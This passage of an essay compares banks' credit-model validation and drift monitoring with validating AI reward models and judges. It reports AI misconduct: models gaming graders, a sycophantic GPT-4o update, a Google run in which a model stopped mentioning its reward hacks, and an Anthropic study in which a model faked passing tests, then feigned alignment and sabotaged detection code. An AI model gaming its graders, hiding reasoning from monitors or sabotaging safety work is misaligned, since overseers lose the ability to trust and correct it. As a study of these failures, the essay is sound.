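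Earlier researchers appear to have missed two further biases. Reward models' scores varied with the position of an answer, both in multiple-choice questions and in free text, and with how closely an answer resembled the writing style of particular language models. Fein and colleagues mention related work in which reward models ranked text from their own family of language models slightly higher. A company that builds its policy, reward model and AI judge from one language model should therefore be wary when the judge gives the policy's style high scores.

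Some biases are fairly easy to remove. To remove length bias, Fein and colleagues subtracted the reward model's average internal activity on concise answers from its average on padded ones, which gave them a direction that represents padding. They then deleted that component before the model calculated its reward. The method reduced biases for length, hedging and position without noticeably harming accuracy. It worked less well on biases for flattery and model style, probably because these are hard to separate from real signs of quality. *Reward Bias Substitution* argues that even a successful correction can cause problems, because when a reward model relies on several correlated cues, correcting one shifts the training pressure to the others.

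A bias can barely show up in an ordinary accuracy test. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) tested reward models on pairs of short ethical scenarios. All five models analysed in detail preferred the longer scenario. Each extra token (a word or part of a word) multiplied the odds of being preferred by between 1.07 and 1.15, so ten extra tokens would multiply them by about two to four. But the two scenarios differed in length by only 0.3 words on average, so adjusting for length changed the accuracy by no more than 0.03. A policy in training is not restricted to such small differences in length. *Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) points out that accuracy tests on clean examples can also miss weaknesses that appear with typos or changes of format.

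AI judges can be even easier to exploit, because a judge may respond to particular words. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, studied AI agents that an automatic optimiser keeps revising to raise a judge's score. The optimiser found the judge's sensitivity to keywords, although nothing in the revision history pointed to it, because copying the judge's phrasing was an easier way to score than doing the task precisely. On 47 contract-analysis cases, exploiting the evaluation raised the pass rate from 68.1% (32 cases) to 100%.

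Rewriting a judge's rubric may not help much. Wahi spent six rounds adjusting a judge of code quality to match reference labels on 54 software repositories. The judge initially graded 46.3% of them correctly. Four rounds of changes to the rubric's content brought no improvement. Making the judge write its reasons before its score then raised the figure to 51.9%, a gain of three repositories over the starting version. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes that people labelled only 15 of the 54 repositories, and a model calibrated on human labels labelled the rest. The experiment is weak evidence that the new format helps, but somewhat better evidence that a judge with a plausible rubric can be wrong about half the time.

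AI judges can agree with each other and still be wrong. Gehrmann asked language models whether summaries were supported by the articles they summarised. Two of the strongest, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, agreed with each other 89% of the time, while human raters agreed only 73% of the time. But the language models matched the human verdicts in only 70% to 74% of cases. Most likely, the two judges relied on the same cues and made many of the same mistakes.

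### Faulty combination and wiring

A combination of graders can fail even when each grader seems fine on its own. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it very sycophantic. The model praised poor ideas, validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later and published a fuller explanation in early May.

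OpenAI said the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. A thumbs-down often marks a real fault, but users also tend to approve of answers that agree with them. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

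A small change in the weights given to graders can flip which answer is preferred, even when neither grader has changed. In an invented example, the main grader gives an honest answer 2 points and a flattering one 1, while the thumbs signal gives them 1 and 4. If the main grader has 80% of the weight, the honest answer wins by 1.8 to 1.6. At 70%, the flattering answer wins by 1.9 to 1.7. Training then pushes the policy toward the new winner on every prompt where this happens.

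OpenAI's tests did not stop the release. Its offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version in a live comparison seemed to like it. The company had no release test for sycophancy, although its staff had discussed the risk for some time. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI relied on the favourable results instead and later called this the wrong decision. The live comparison was particularly weak evidence because it measured whether users liked the answers, which was close to what the new reward signal had trained the model to achieve. A model that had learned to flatter would do well on both the reward signal and the comparison.

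Google made a simpler mistake. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of trouble. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning too. The model could then avoid the penalty either by taking fewer shortcuts or by no longer writing about them.

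It mostly did the latter. The measurements come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). Over the run, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features associated with reward hacking became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of hacks that went unmentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run after Google hid the model's thoughts, talk about hacking stayed roughly constant, so the penalty is probably the cause.

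If hacks increased in proportion to those features, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start, and the number of silent ones rose from about 11 to about 46. Someone counting suspicious words would have concluded that the problem had shrunk by more than half. The run was small and did not contribute to any production model, so it did little harm. Google cites it as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

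### Spread to other behaviour

Anthropic's November 2025 study, written with researchers from Redwood Research, found that a grading failure can cause damage far beyond the behaviour being scored. The researchers gave a pretrained language model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, either in its prompt or through additional training documents. One trick is to end the program early with a signal that means "success", so that the tests appear to pass without having run. The researchers then trained the model by reinforcement learning on some of the coding tasks that Anthropic used to train its real products.

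The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. At about the same point in training, it began to misbehave in other ways that no grader had rewarded. It cooperated with malicious users, reasoned about harmful goals, and pretended to share its developers' aims. When asked simple questions about its goals, it reasoned about faking good behaviour in half its responses. When the researchers had it work on code for detecting reward hacking, including code for the study itself, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time.

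After Anthropic gave the model standard safety training on chat-style prompts, the model behaved well in chat-style tests but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting worked better. It went on cheating, but the wider misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%. This suggests that the spread depends on what cheating implies about the kind of system the model is. Cheating seems more likely to generalise to other forms of defiance when it goes against the developers' wishes than when they have permitted it.

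The experiment shows that real training tasks can produce such spread, but it provides little evidence of how often this happens in commercial training, because the researchers made cheating more likely by supplying the tricks and selecting the tasks. There is also looser evidence from models already in use. The post *why do models task game*, which mainly studies the Chinese model DeepSeek v4 Pro, suggests that rates of bad behaviour may be correlated across tasks as different as gaming a coding assignment and answering confidently about a software tool that doesn't exist. The cause may be a general tendency in the model, but according to the post it could equally be something like the developer's priorities.

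During tests, AI systems have also tried to find out how they are scored. Schoen, of Apollo Research, and Nitishinskaya, of OpenAI, observe that models' awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of some alignment evaluations.

### Error, misuse and the limits of the comparison with lending

Most of these failures fit one of the two categories banks use for model risk, error and misuse, but the categories fit less well the more a failure depends on the policy's own behaviour.

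| Failure | Bank heading | Nearest case in lending |
|---|---|---|
| Over-optimisation | Misuse, beyond the range where the grader is reliable | Applicants learn to raise their scores |
| Learned bias | Error in the data | A scorecard picks up a passing pattern in old loans |
| The GPT-4o update | Error in combining signals, then misplaced trust in test results | A lender reweights its scorecard and ignores its loan officers' doubts |
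| Google's penalty | Error in installation | Applicants stop volunteering facts that count against them |
| Spread of misbehaviour | Error in the grader, but the heading misses the harm | None |

Learned bias is the failure most familiar to banks. A scorecard built in a boom may treat a job as safe because few people in it defaulted in those years, much as a reward model treats longer answers as better. Banks would also recognise the GPT-4o update, in which managers trusted good numbers over experts' unease.

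Over-optimisation is harder to classify. A reward model can be quite accurate on answers from the starting policy but unreliable on those from the trained one. Relying on it for the latter is misuse, like applying a scorecard built for salaried borrowers to the self-employed. But the scorecard does not create self-employed borrowers, whereas AI training itself produces the unfamiliar answers and makes more of exactly those that the reward model overrates.

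Google's accident has a partial counterpart in lending, where applicants also stop disclosing things that get them turned down. But a lender can often check an applicant's debts with a credit bureau, while a model's written reasoning may be the best evidence its developer has of why it did something.

In Anthropic's experiment, faulty graders on coding tasks were enough to produce a model that sabotaged safety research. Nothing in lending resembles this spread of misbehaviour, since a borrower who gets a loan because of a faulty scorecard does not start forging documents at work as a result. If a company ranked its graders by exposure, one of the two parts of materiality in the American guidance of 2026, a grader for a few hundred coding exercises would rank near the bottom. The company would instead have to rank each grader by what the policy it trains will later be able to do, however narrow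 the tasks that the grader scores.

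## Validation: testing a scorer against outcomes

Validation means having people who did not build a model test whether it is sound and fit for its stated use. Banks test their riskiest models hardest, and an AI company that has ranked its reward models and AI judges by risk could do the same. A bank can eventually check a credit score against whether borrowers repaid or defaulted. Reward models and AI judges have no outcome that clear to check against, which causes most of the difficulty in applying the banks' method to them.

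### Testing a credit score

Validators usually begin with the design. They question the choice of inputs, what the developers counted as a default, which years the old loans came from, and whether each input moves the score in a sensible direction. If the formula rewards applicants for missed payments, something is probably wrong with the data, even if the formula fits well. They also run the model on loans the developers did not use to build it, preferably including some from a later period, because a formula can fit its own sample by luck.

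They then measure ranking power, which is how well the score separates borrowers who default from those who repay. The usual measure is the AUC ("area under the curve"), which equals the chance that a randomly chosen defaulter has a worse score than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. Suppose four borrowers repaid, with estimated probabilities of default of 1%, 2%, 3% and 6%, and two defaulted, with estimates of 4% and 8%. That makes eight pairs of a defaulter and a repayer. The model ranks every pair correctly except the one where the repayer had 6% and the defaulter 4%, so the AUC is 7/8, or 0.875.

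Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. Banks often restate AUC as the Gini coefficient, 2 × AUC − 1, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking. Here the Gini is 0.75. The Basel Committee sets international standards for bank supervision. Its *Studies on the Validation of Internal Rating Systems* covers both measures and the link between them, and calls the Gini the "accuracy ratio".

Both figures depend only on how the model ranks the borrowers. If the model doubled every estimate, the AUC would still be 0.875, but the bank would expect twice as many defaults. Validators therefore test calibration separately, by comparing the predicted number of defaults with the actual number.

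For example, a bank might estimate a 2% probability of default for each of 1,000 loans, expect 20 defaults, and count 31. If borrowers default independently, the standard deviation of the count is √(1,000 × 0.02 × 0.98), or about 4.4, so 31 defaults is about 2.5 standard deviations above the expected number. Under the exact binomial distribution, 31 or more defaults would occur only about 1.3% of the time if the 2% estimate were right.

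The model may still be right, because borrowers don't default independently. A recession or the closure of a large employer hits many of them at once. Suppose the true default rate averages 2% but varies from year to year with a standard deviation of one percentage point. The standard deviation of the number of defaults then rises from 4.4 to about 11, so 31 defaults would be about one standard deviation above the mean, which is not unusual.

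In *Systematic Backtesting of Probability of Default Models with Regulatory Data*, a European Banking Authority staff paper, Casellina, Chionsini and colleagues (2026) tested EU banks' estimates of default probability for loans to small and medium-sized companies between 2017 and 2024. Under the standard binomial test, the banks had underestimated defaults on as much as 16.7% of the lending. The figure fell to about 3% when the test allowed for borrowers defaulting together and for bad years following bad years. The estimates are also long-run averages, so one year's defaults can't refute them.

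The validator therefore checks the default count for errors and looks at other years and other groups of borrowers. If the excess persists but the ranking, as measured by the AUC, has not worsened, the estimates are simply too low and the bank can recalibrate them. Adding 0.45 to the constant b₀ in the logistic formula raises a 2% estimate to 3.1% and leaves the order of the borrowers unchanged. If the ranking has worsened too, the bank probably has to rebuild the model. In the meantime, it can tighten its cut-off.

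Supervisors want these results in a form they can compare. The ECB's *Instructions for reporting the validation results of internal models* (2019) set out a common group of tests for each approved credit model, normally covering one year of outcomes. They also warn against reading too much into small samples, which applies even more strongly to graders.

### Ranking and calibration for a grader

The ranking test for credit scores needs little change to work for reward models. Developers collect prompts with two answers each, one known to be better, and count how often the reward model scores the better answer higher. Like the AUC, this accuracy is the share of pairs ranked correctly. But the AUC compares any defaulter with any repayer, while rewards can only be compared between answers to the same prompt.

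Bank-style calibration tests also work, at least for reward models. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a reward gap of 1 predicts that 73% of people will prefer the higher-scoring answer. A validator can collect 1,000 pairs of answers with about that gap and ask people to choose the better answer in each. If they choose the higher-scoring answer in only 650 pairs, against an expected 731, the shortfall is nearly six standard deviations and the reward model is overconfident.

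An overconfident reward model inflates the gaps between rewards, which weakens the penalty for moving away from the original model during training. Doubling every reward has the same effect on the ideal policy as halving τ, the strength of that penalty. A company might therefore choose a cautious τ without realizing that the inflated gaps had cancelled much of the caution.

*Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) measured the calibration of published reward models by grouping their predictions by confidence and comparing each group's confidence with the share of its predictions that were correct. Well-calibrated models tended to be accurate too, but not always, so a validator would want to test both calibration and accuracy. An AI judge's score of 7 out of 10 is not a prediction, so someone has to decide what should be true of answers that score 7 before anyone can test the judge's calibration.

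### Agreement with people

Developers usually report how often an AI judge agrees with human labels, but the raw percentage can mislead. Suppose a company compares its new model with its old one on 500 prompts, and both a person and an AI judge pick the better answer in each pair.

| | Judge prefers new | Judge prefers old | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person prefers new | 325 | 25 | 350 |
| Person prefers old | 75 | 75 | 150 |
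| Total | 400 | 100 | 500 |

They agree on 400 pairs, or 80%. But a judge that always picked the new model, without reading anything, would agree with the person 70% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. The person picks the new model 70% of the time and the judge 80%, so two people choosing at random at those rates would agree 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 62% of the time. Kappa is the share of the remaining room that the judge actually fills:

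κ = (0.80 − 0.62) / (1 − 0.62) ≈ 0.47

The judge that always picks the new model gets a kappa of 0.

Kappa does not show which model the judge's errors favour, and this matters for a release decision. In 75 of the 100 disagreements, the judge favours the new model. If its errors favoured neither model, the expected number would be about 50, with a standard deviation of 5. The judge is clearly biased toward the new model, and it reports an 80% win rate where the person would report 70%. A validator should test for this bias directly, in the same way as for an excess of defaults.

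People also disagree with each other, which limits how well any judge can score. Suppose a second person labels the same pairs and agrees with the first on 82% of them. One simple explanation is that each person picks the better answer 90% of the time and errs independently, since 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. A perfect judge would then match either person only 90% of the time. The usual benchmark is that a judge should agree with people as often as they agree with each other, which here is 82%. A judge that meets this benchmark is about as good as one person, but still below the 90% ceiling.

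Several recent papers report judges that agree with humans about as well as humans agree with each other. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), which tests models for undesirable behaviour, the judge agreed with annotators 86.7% of the time (κ = 0.71), and pairs of annotators agreed with each other 88.9% of the time (κ = 0.76). With 90 items, a two-point gap is within sampling error. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) classified how models respond when users disagree with them, and found a kappa of 0.52 between judge and human and 0.54 between two humans.

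The benchmark is easier to meet when human raters barely agree with each other. In *Beyond Social Pressure* (2026), two humans and a judge labeled whether a model had given in to a user's pressure. The humans reached a kappa of only 0.395 on 30 shared items, and the judge reached 0.405 to 0.469. The paper attributes the low agreement more to ambiguous cases near the boundary than to the judge, which is plausible. Even so, a validator should send the label back for a clearer definition before approving anything trained on it.

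An AI judge that is as good as one person is more dangerous to use in training than that person. Different people make different mistakes, some of which cancel out, but a single judge repeats its mistakes, and a policy that produces thousands of answers can learn which mistakes raise its score.

Many judging systems combine several decisions into one label, so an error in any of them can make the label wrong. If a label needs three independent judgments, each right 90% of the time, all three are right only 73% of the time. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) therefore validated the final labels behind its published figures instead of each judge's individual decisions. An AI company could likewise validate the total score that its graders send to training.

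### RewardBench 2 and Reward Auditor

The nearest thing reward models have to a standard examination is a public benchmark, a fixed set of test questions. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, assembled 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them previously unreleased questions from real users. For most prompts, the reward model has to give the highest score to the one right answer among four, so guessing earns 25%. The prompts cover six areas:

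| Area | Prompts | What the reward model has to recognise |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | An answer without factual errors |
| Precise instructions | 160 | An answer that obeys a rule such as "no letter u" |
| Mathematics | 183 | The correct solution |
| Safety | 450 | A proper refusal or a proper response |
| Focus | 495 | An answer that stays on the question |
| Ties | 102 | Several equally right answers, all above the wrong ones |

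The final score is the unweighted average of the six scores. At publication, the best reward model scored 84.1, with 98.4 on focus but only 66.3 on precise instructions. Leading models scored 20 or more points lower than on the original RewardBench, which offered only two answers per prompt.

The benchmark's own labels also need validating. Malik and colleagues checked the labels for precise instructions with a program and those for mathematics by hand. For factuality, they had two language models judge each answer and kept the label when both agreed, with spot checks by people. Gehrmann's experiment showed that such agreement between models can prove little. Gehrmann adds that a company's reward model encodes the company's own rules, such as which requests to refuse, so a general benchmark may penalise the model for doing what the company wants.

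Reward Auditor, a test by Zang and colleagues, checks whether a reward model remains reliable when the wording or format changes but the substance does not. It makes five kinds of change to the prompt, such as adding typing errors or an irrelevant web link, and five to the answers, such as substituting synonyms, adding length or translating them into another language.

For each pair of answers, the test records the reward model's confidence in the better one before and after the change. The effect size is the average fall in confidence divided by the standard deviation of the falls. An average fall of 6 points with a standard deviation of 12 gives an effect size of 0.5. To check whether luck could explain the result, the test randomly flips the sign of each fall, repeats this many times, and counts how often the average fall is at least as large as the real one. Ten independent tests at the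 usual 5% level would give at least one false alarm 40% of the time, so Zang and colleagues also correct for running many tests.

An audit of 26 reward models on chat prompts reported that 21 failed to hold up against both changes to the prompt and changes to the answers. The detailed results differ somewhat. They show a statistically significant loss of confidence in 22 models under at least one change, but in only 15 under both kinds. Translation was the most damaging change and affected all 22. The models held up much better in mathematics and code than in chat and safety, where quality is more a matter of judgment.

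### Whether test scores predict the result of training

A validator's approval means little if a scorer can pass every test and still train a bad policy. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) calls the difference between a reward model's benchmark accuracy and the quality of the policy it produces the "proxy gap." *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the top reward models of the time, those with higher scores on the original RewardBench tended to produce worse policies.

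RewardBench 2 scores predict how well a reward model selects answers, but they poorly predict how well it works in reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each choose the best of 16 answers, and the benchmark score correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the chosen answers. They then used 17 reward models in reinforcement learning. The lowest scorers trained worse policies, but reward models scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 did about equally well. Some of the top scorers did badly because they came from a different line of language models than the policy. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply the recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own base model.

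Part of the explanation is that choosing the best of 16 answers requires only a correct ranking, whereas reinforcement learning also depends on how far apart the scores are. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, proved that a reward model that ranks every answer correctly can still train a policy extremely slowly if it gives nearly the same reward to all the answers the policy is likely to write. The minimum training time grows with the inverse cube root of the variance of those rewards, so if the variance falls by a factor of 1,000, the minimum rises tenfold.

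They also tested this on a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, using a separate reward model as the source of truth. Of the six reward models they compared, one ranked every pair correctly but had deliberately compressed rewards, and it improved the policy more slowly than less accurate ones. After one pass through the training prompts, the correlation with true improvement was −0.28 for accuracy on the policy's own answers, 0.83 for reward variance, and 0.94 for a combination of variance and accuracy.

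These correlations illustrate the theorem more than they measure a general relationship, because they come from six reward models, one of which was built to demonstrate the effect. Accuracy also matters more as training goes on. Razin and colleagues found that with a less accurate reward model, true quality stopped rising earlier and could start to fall.

A larger comparison had a similar result. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) trained four small language models with each of 13 reward models. The correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the language model's true improvement stayed below 0.4 and was negative in some settings. Accuracy on RewardBench 2 predicted improvement less well than accuracy on pairs drawn from the training prompts.

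Shang and colleagues' explanation is that some errors do more harm than others. Overrating a terrible answer encourages reward hacking, while underrating a mediocre one may help, because a policy that often writes mediocre answers can get stuck on them when they receive a decent reward. Ordinary accuracy counts both mistakes equally. An adjusted version, which ignores a wrong ranking when the inferior answer still scores below the policy's average, usually predicted outcomes better, though still weakly.

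The most encouraging result concerns judges that write out their reasons. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared two such judges with almost identical accuracy on three benchmarks (87.9% and 88.5% on RewardBench 2, for example). The policy trained with one kept improving and the other policy collapsed, although rewards rose steadily for both. The judge used to train the policy that collapsed was more likely to give the right verdict for a bad reason, such as preferring a sympathetic answer because it had bullet points. On one benchmark, it did so in 59% of its correct verdicts, against 40% for the other judge.

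Among the judges that Lai and colleagues used for training, a judge's accuracy had a correlation of only 0.22 to 0.38 with the later performance of the policy it trained. When they counted a verdict as correct only if the reason was also sound, the correlation rose to between 0.92 and 0.96. The comparison covers only a handful of judges, and the researchers had trained several of them to give sound reasons. Google's Gemini 3 Pro also supplied the reference reasons and decided whether each judge's reasons matched them. Still, a validator could easily adopt this measure, and it is the most promising way so far to find what an accuracy test misses.

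### When no default arrives

A loan has a due date, and once a bank has chosen a definition of default, often 90 days overdue, two clerks reviewing the same files should count the same number of defaults. When someone asks a chatbot how to make up with a sister after a quarrel, there is no set date for judging the advice. The user may never find out whether other advice would have worked better, and two sensible people could disagree about how good the answer was.

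When the fact is missing, a company might use experts' verdicts instead. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) had five experts label the same outputs and compared its AI judges with the pooled labels. The kappas on three different questions were 0.77, 0.82 and 0.84, all within the range found between pairs of experts. The comparison slightly favors the judges, because a pooled label contains less random error than any one expert's. In the earlier example, where each person is right 90% of the time, a majority of three is right about 97% of the time.

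Pooling experts' ratings removes random error, but not mistakes that all the experts share. It also hides genuine disagreement. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025) shows that when an item has no single right rating, forcing the ratings into one label can lead a company to choose the wrong judge. In its experiments, existing methods chose judges that performed up to 34% worse than those chosen by alternative methods.

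Tasks with checkable answers provide an outcome closer to a loan default, because whether a solution to an equation is correct doesn't depend on who marks it. But Shang and colleagues note that mathematics checkers usually ignore the intermediate steps and sometimes misread the final answer, and that unit tests are always incomplete. The more serious problem is that these tasks may not represent the other tasks the grader scores. Zang and colleagues found reward models robust in mathematics and code but brittle in chat. A company that validates a reward model on equations and then uses it to train a general chatbot is misusing the model by the banks' definition.

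The remaining substitute is the behaviour of the trained system, which a company can examine after a short training run with the new grader. This is the only one of these tests that covers the grader's actual use, so it probably deserves the most weight when a company decides whether to approve a grader for training. But each training run gives the company only one outcome, whereas a bank gets a thousand outcomes from a thousand loans. The outcome of a training run also depends on the starting policy, the prompts and the training algorithm. The comparisons by Malik and colleagues and by Shang and colleagues are among the largest of their kind, and they used only 17 and 13 reward models.

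The trained policy also has to be graded, and the grader can be as unreliable as the scorer being tested. In many of these experiments, the grader was another reward model or an AI judge. User ratings can mislead too, as OpenAI found with the GPT-4o update. It would be better to measure outcomes that neither a grader nor a pleased user can inflate, such as whether code still works a month later or whether the sources in an answer exist. A company could count these much as a bank counts defaults, though they cover only part of what it wants from a chatbot.

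A bank also has an advantage in timing, because it learns about a bad scorecard through many small losses and can stop lending partway. An AI company that learns from its users that a grader was bad has already released the model to all of them.

### Rejected applicants and answers not yet written

Banks are missing outcomes too, because a lender never learns whether the applicants it turned down would have repaid. It therefore builds and tests its scorecard on the ones it accepted. Suppose a lender used to refuse anyone with a recent missed payment unless a loan officer saw a good reason for an exception. Its records would include only a few such borrowers, all hand-picked, and suppose most of them repaid. A scorecard built on those records would barely lower an applicant's score for a missed payment, and a validator who tested it on the same lender's loans would find nothing wrong. The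 losses would begin when the lender used the scorecard to accept applicants with missed payments whom no loan officer had picked.

Lenders have partial remedies, which they call reject inference. They can give extra weight to the accepted borrowers who most resemble the rejected ones. This assumes that accepted and rejected applicants with the same recorded details default at the same rate, which is false because loan officers hand-pick applicants. A better remedy is to collect new data, either by buying credit bureau records of how rejected applicants handled loans from other lenders, or by accepting a small random sample of applicants below the cut-off and bearing the losses.

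A grader's test set has a similar gap, since it lacks the kinds of answers that the policy hasn't yet learned to produce. This gap is more dangerous than the lender's, because training steers the policy toward whatever the grader scores highly, including answers that the grader overrates and no validator has seen. Applicants below the lender's cut-off do no harm as long as the lender keeps rejecting them.

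A fixed test set can mislead even at the start of training, as an experiment by Razin and colleagues shows. They trained one reward model on answers from a public dataset and another on answers written by the policy itself. The first ranked 76% of the dataset's pairs correctly but only 59% of pairs that the policy wrote. The second ranked 63% and 66% correctly. A validator who used only the dataset would have approved the first, but reward models with that accuracy pattern worked poorly for training policies and tended to cause reward hacking.

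An AI company can collect its missing data much faster than a lender can. The lender has to make the risky loans and wait perhaps a year to see whether borrowers repay them. The company can stop training, draw new answers from the current policy and have people label them within days. Five hundred newly labeled pairs of answers would be enough to measure the grader's accuracy to within about four percentage points.

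How often the company needs to validate the grader depends on the length of the training run. Shang and colleagues proved, for a simplified kind of policy, that a grader's errors on very improbable answers hardly affect training. But the threshold for "very improbable" shrinks exponentially as training continues. A validator can therefore concentrate on the kinds of answer the policy already gives if the run is short, but a long run needs continued monitoring because a single validation at the start can't be enough.

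### Reviewing the design of a neural grader

A validator can read a scorecard line by line and object to a weight, but can't do the same for a reward model with thousands of unnamed features. When reviewing a model's theory is impractical, the Federal Reserve's 2026 guidance suggests using interpretability measures, which show what drives the model's output, or comparing the model with others.

Much of an ordinary design review is still possible. Validators can examine who labelled the training pairs, what instructions they had, and whether the preferred answers were systematically longer. They can also question the Bradley–Terry formula, which gives each answer a single quality score and treats disagreement between people as random. If half of a chatbot's users want brief answers and the other half want detailed ones, the formula will produce a compromise that may suit neither group, and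 collecting more labels won't fix this.

A grader's stated use needs to be much more specific than is usual for a scorecard. Razin and colleagues found that the best reward model for one policy was not the best for another, and Malik and colleagues found the same problem when the reward model and policy came from different model lines. Approval should name the policy, the kinds of prompt and the training method. It could also limit how far the policy may move from its starting point before someone tests the grader again.

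Validators can learn what a neural grader responds to by changing one feature of an answer at a time and watching the score. They can pad a correct answer, add a hedge or swap in synonyms, as Fein and colleagues and Zang and colleagues did. If a judge explains its verdicts, validators can also check its reasons, as Lai and colleagues did. But the stated reasons may not be what caused the verdict, so validators should still run the other tests on a judge that gives sound reasons.

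These methods find only the biases that a validator thinks to look for, but a policy in training can learn to exploit any scorer error that raises its score, including errors no one has identified.

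## Drift monitoring: noticing when a score stops meaning what it did

A bank may use a validated scorecard for years while its customers, its products and the economy change. It therefore keeps checking for drift, a change over time in a model's inputs or performance. Drift can be much faster for a reward model, because training changes the answers it scores and steers them towards ones it scores too highly.

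### What banks watch

A bank can see drift earliest in its applicants, because it knows their incomes, debts and scores on the day they apply. Each month it can compare them with the people in the sample it used to build the scorecard. If it has begun advertising to students, the average income will fall and the spread of scores will probably shift within weeks.

Defaults are better evidence but take longer to arrive. According to the FDIC's *Scoring and Modeling* (2024), a chapter of its credit card examination manual that dates from 2007, FICO credit scores rank people by how likely they are to fall seriously behind on payments in the next 24 months. A bank that waits for the full result is judging decisions it made two years earlier. In the meantime, examiners can compare the share of late payers in each score band. If borrowers who score 700 to 719 fall behind more often than those who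 score 680 to 699, the scorecard may have started to rank people wrongly.

Banks also track overrides, the cases where a loan officer approves someone below the cut-off or declines someone above it. A rising number of overrides suggests that staff no longer trust the score. If borrowers approved below the cut-off repay as well as those above it, the officers are noticing something the scorecard doesn't capture.

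The response depends on the cause. If the change is small and probably brief, the FDIC accepts that a bank may leave the model alone. Otherwise the bank can lend to a narrower group, or build or buy a model based on more recent borrowers. Moving the cut-off is one of the most common responses and often the easiest.

Under the Federal Reserve's 2026 guidance, each bank sets its own performance thresholds and considers adjusting, recalibrating or rebuilding a model that persistently falls outside them. The guidance gives no numbers, so many banks use conventional ones.

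### The population stability index

The best-known custom concerns the population stability index, or PSI. The bank divides the scores into bands and compares the share of applicants now in each band ("actual") with the share in the sample it used to build the model ("expected"):

PSI = sum over bands of (actual − expected) × ln(actual / expected)

Suppose the original sample had a quarter of applicants in each of four bands, and the shares are now 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%.

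| Band | Expected | Actual | Difference | ln(actual/expected) | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest scores | 0.25 | 0.10 | −0.15 | −0.916 | 0.137 |
| Second | 0.25 | 0.20 | −0.05 | −0.223 | 0.011 |
| Third | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.182 | 0.009 |
| Highest scores | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.470 | 0.071 |

The total is about 0.23, so this bank would investigate. By custom, a value below 0.10 needs no action, a value between 0.10 and 0.25 calls for investigation, and a value above 0.25 may mean rebuilding the model.

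Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues (2023), in *The Population Resemblance Statistic*, trace these marks to a 1994 work by Lewis, who used them in an example without tying them to a particular size of shift or allowing for the number of applicants. Even when the population hasn't changed, chance pushes the index above zero. On average it will be roughly the number of bands minus one, divided by the number of applicants. With four bands and 1,000 applicants that average is 0.003, so a reading of 0.23 is strong evidence of change. With ten bands and 50 applicants the average is 0.18, so the same reading could be chance.

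In simulations by Potgieter and colleagues with ten bands and 50 applicants, the index reached 0.25, the mark for rebuilding, 24% of the time even though nothing had changed. When they simulated a moderate real shift, with a true index of 0.10, the index reached that mark in 55% of samples of 50 but in only 0.03% of samples of 500. Lewis's rule does not call for rebuilding at 0.10, so the larger samples gave the right result, and the clearest fault is false alarms at small lenders. Potgieter and colleagues also worry that large lenders will overlook shifts that matter. They propose that a bank first decide how much change it can tolerate, such as five percentage points in any band, and then test whether the change exceeds that.

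Burakov and Sudjianto (2026), in *The Hidden Statistics Behind Credit Risk*, keep the index but add error bars. In their loan application data, the weekly index for one input, the number of credit inquiries, jumped in April 2020. Lockdown had cut applications to as few as 82 in a week, and the error bar was very wide. From May the index was lower than in April but still elevated, and its error bar stayed above zero, which they read as real drift. Checking whether the error bar excludes zero is a useful way to sort alarms, but it is only a rough test because the index can never be negative.

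They also point out that the index is a symmetrised KL divergence, which adds the divergence of the new distribution from the old to that of the old from the new. Banks therefore already monitor their applicants with a measure closely related to the one AI developers use to limit how far a policy moves in training.

Even a precise index shows only that the applicants have changed. In the worked example, they moved into higher bands, but the scorecard may still predict their defaults well. The distribution of scores can also stay the same while a given score comes to mean a higher risk.

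### How lenders broke the credit score

American subprime lenders, who made mortgages to people with weak credit records, changed what a credit score meant in the years before the 2008 crisis. Rajan, Seru and Vig (2015), in *The failure of models that predict failure*, trace the change to securitisation, or selling loans on to investors. The details here come from their 2009 working paper of the same title.

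A lender that keeps a loan has reason to check more than the credit score, such as whether the borrower's job is secure or whether the appraiser inflated the value of the house. These checks take time, and the lender can't prove the results to an outsider. Investors therefore priced loans on what they could verify, chiefly the credit score and the size of the loan relative to the home's value. A lender that planned to sell its loans had little reason to find out anything else.

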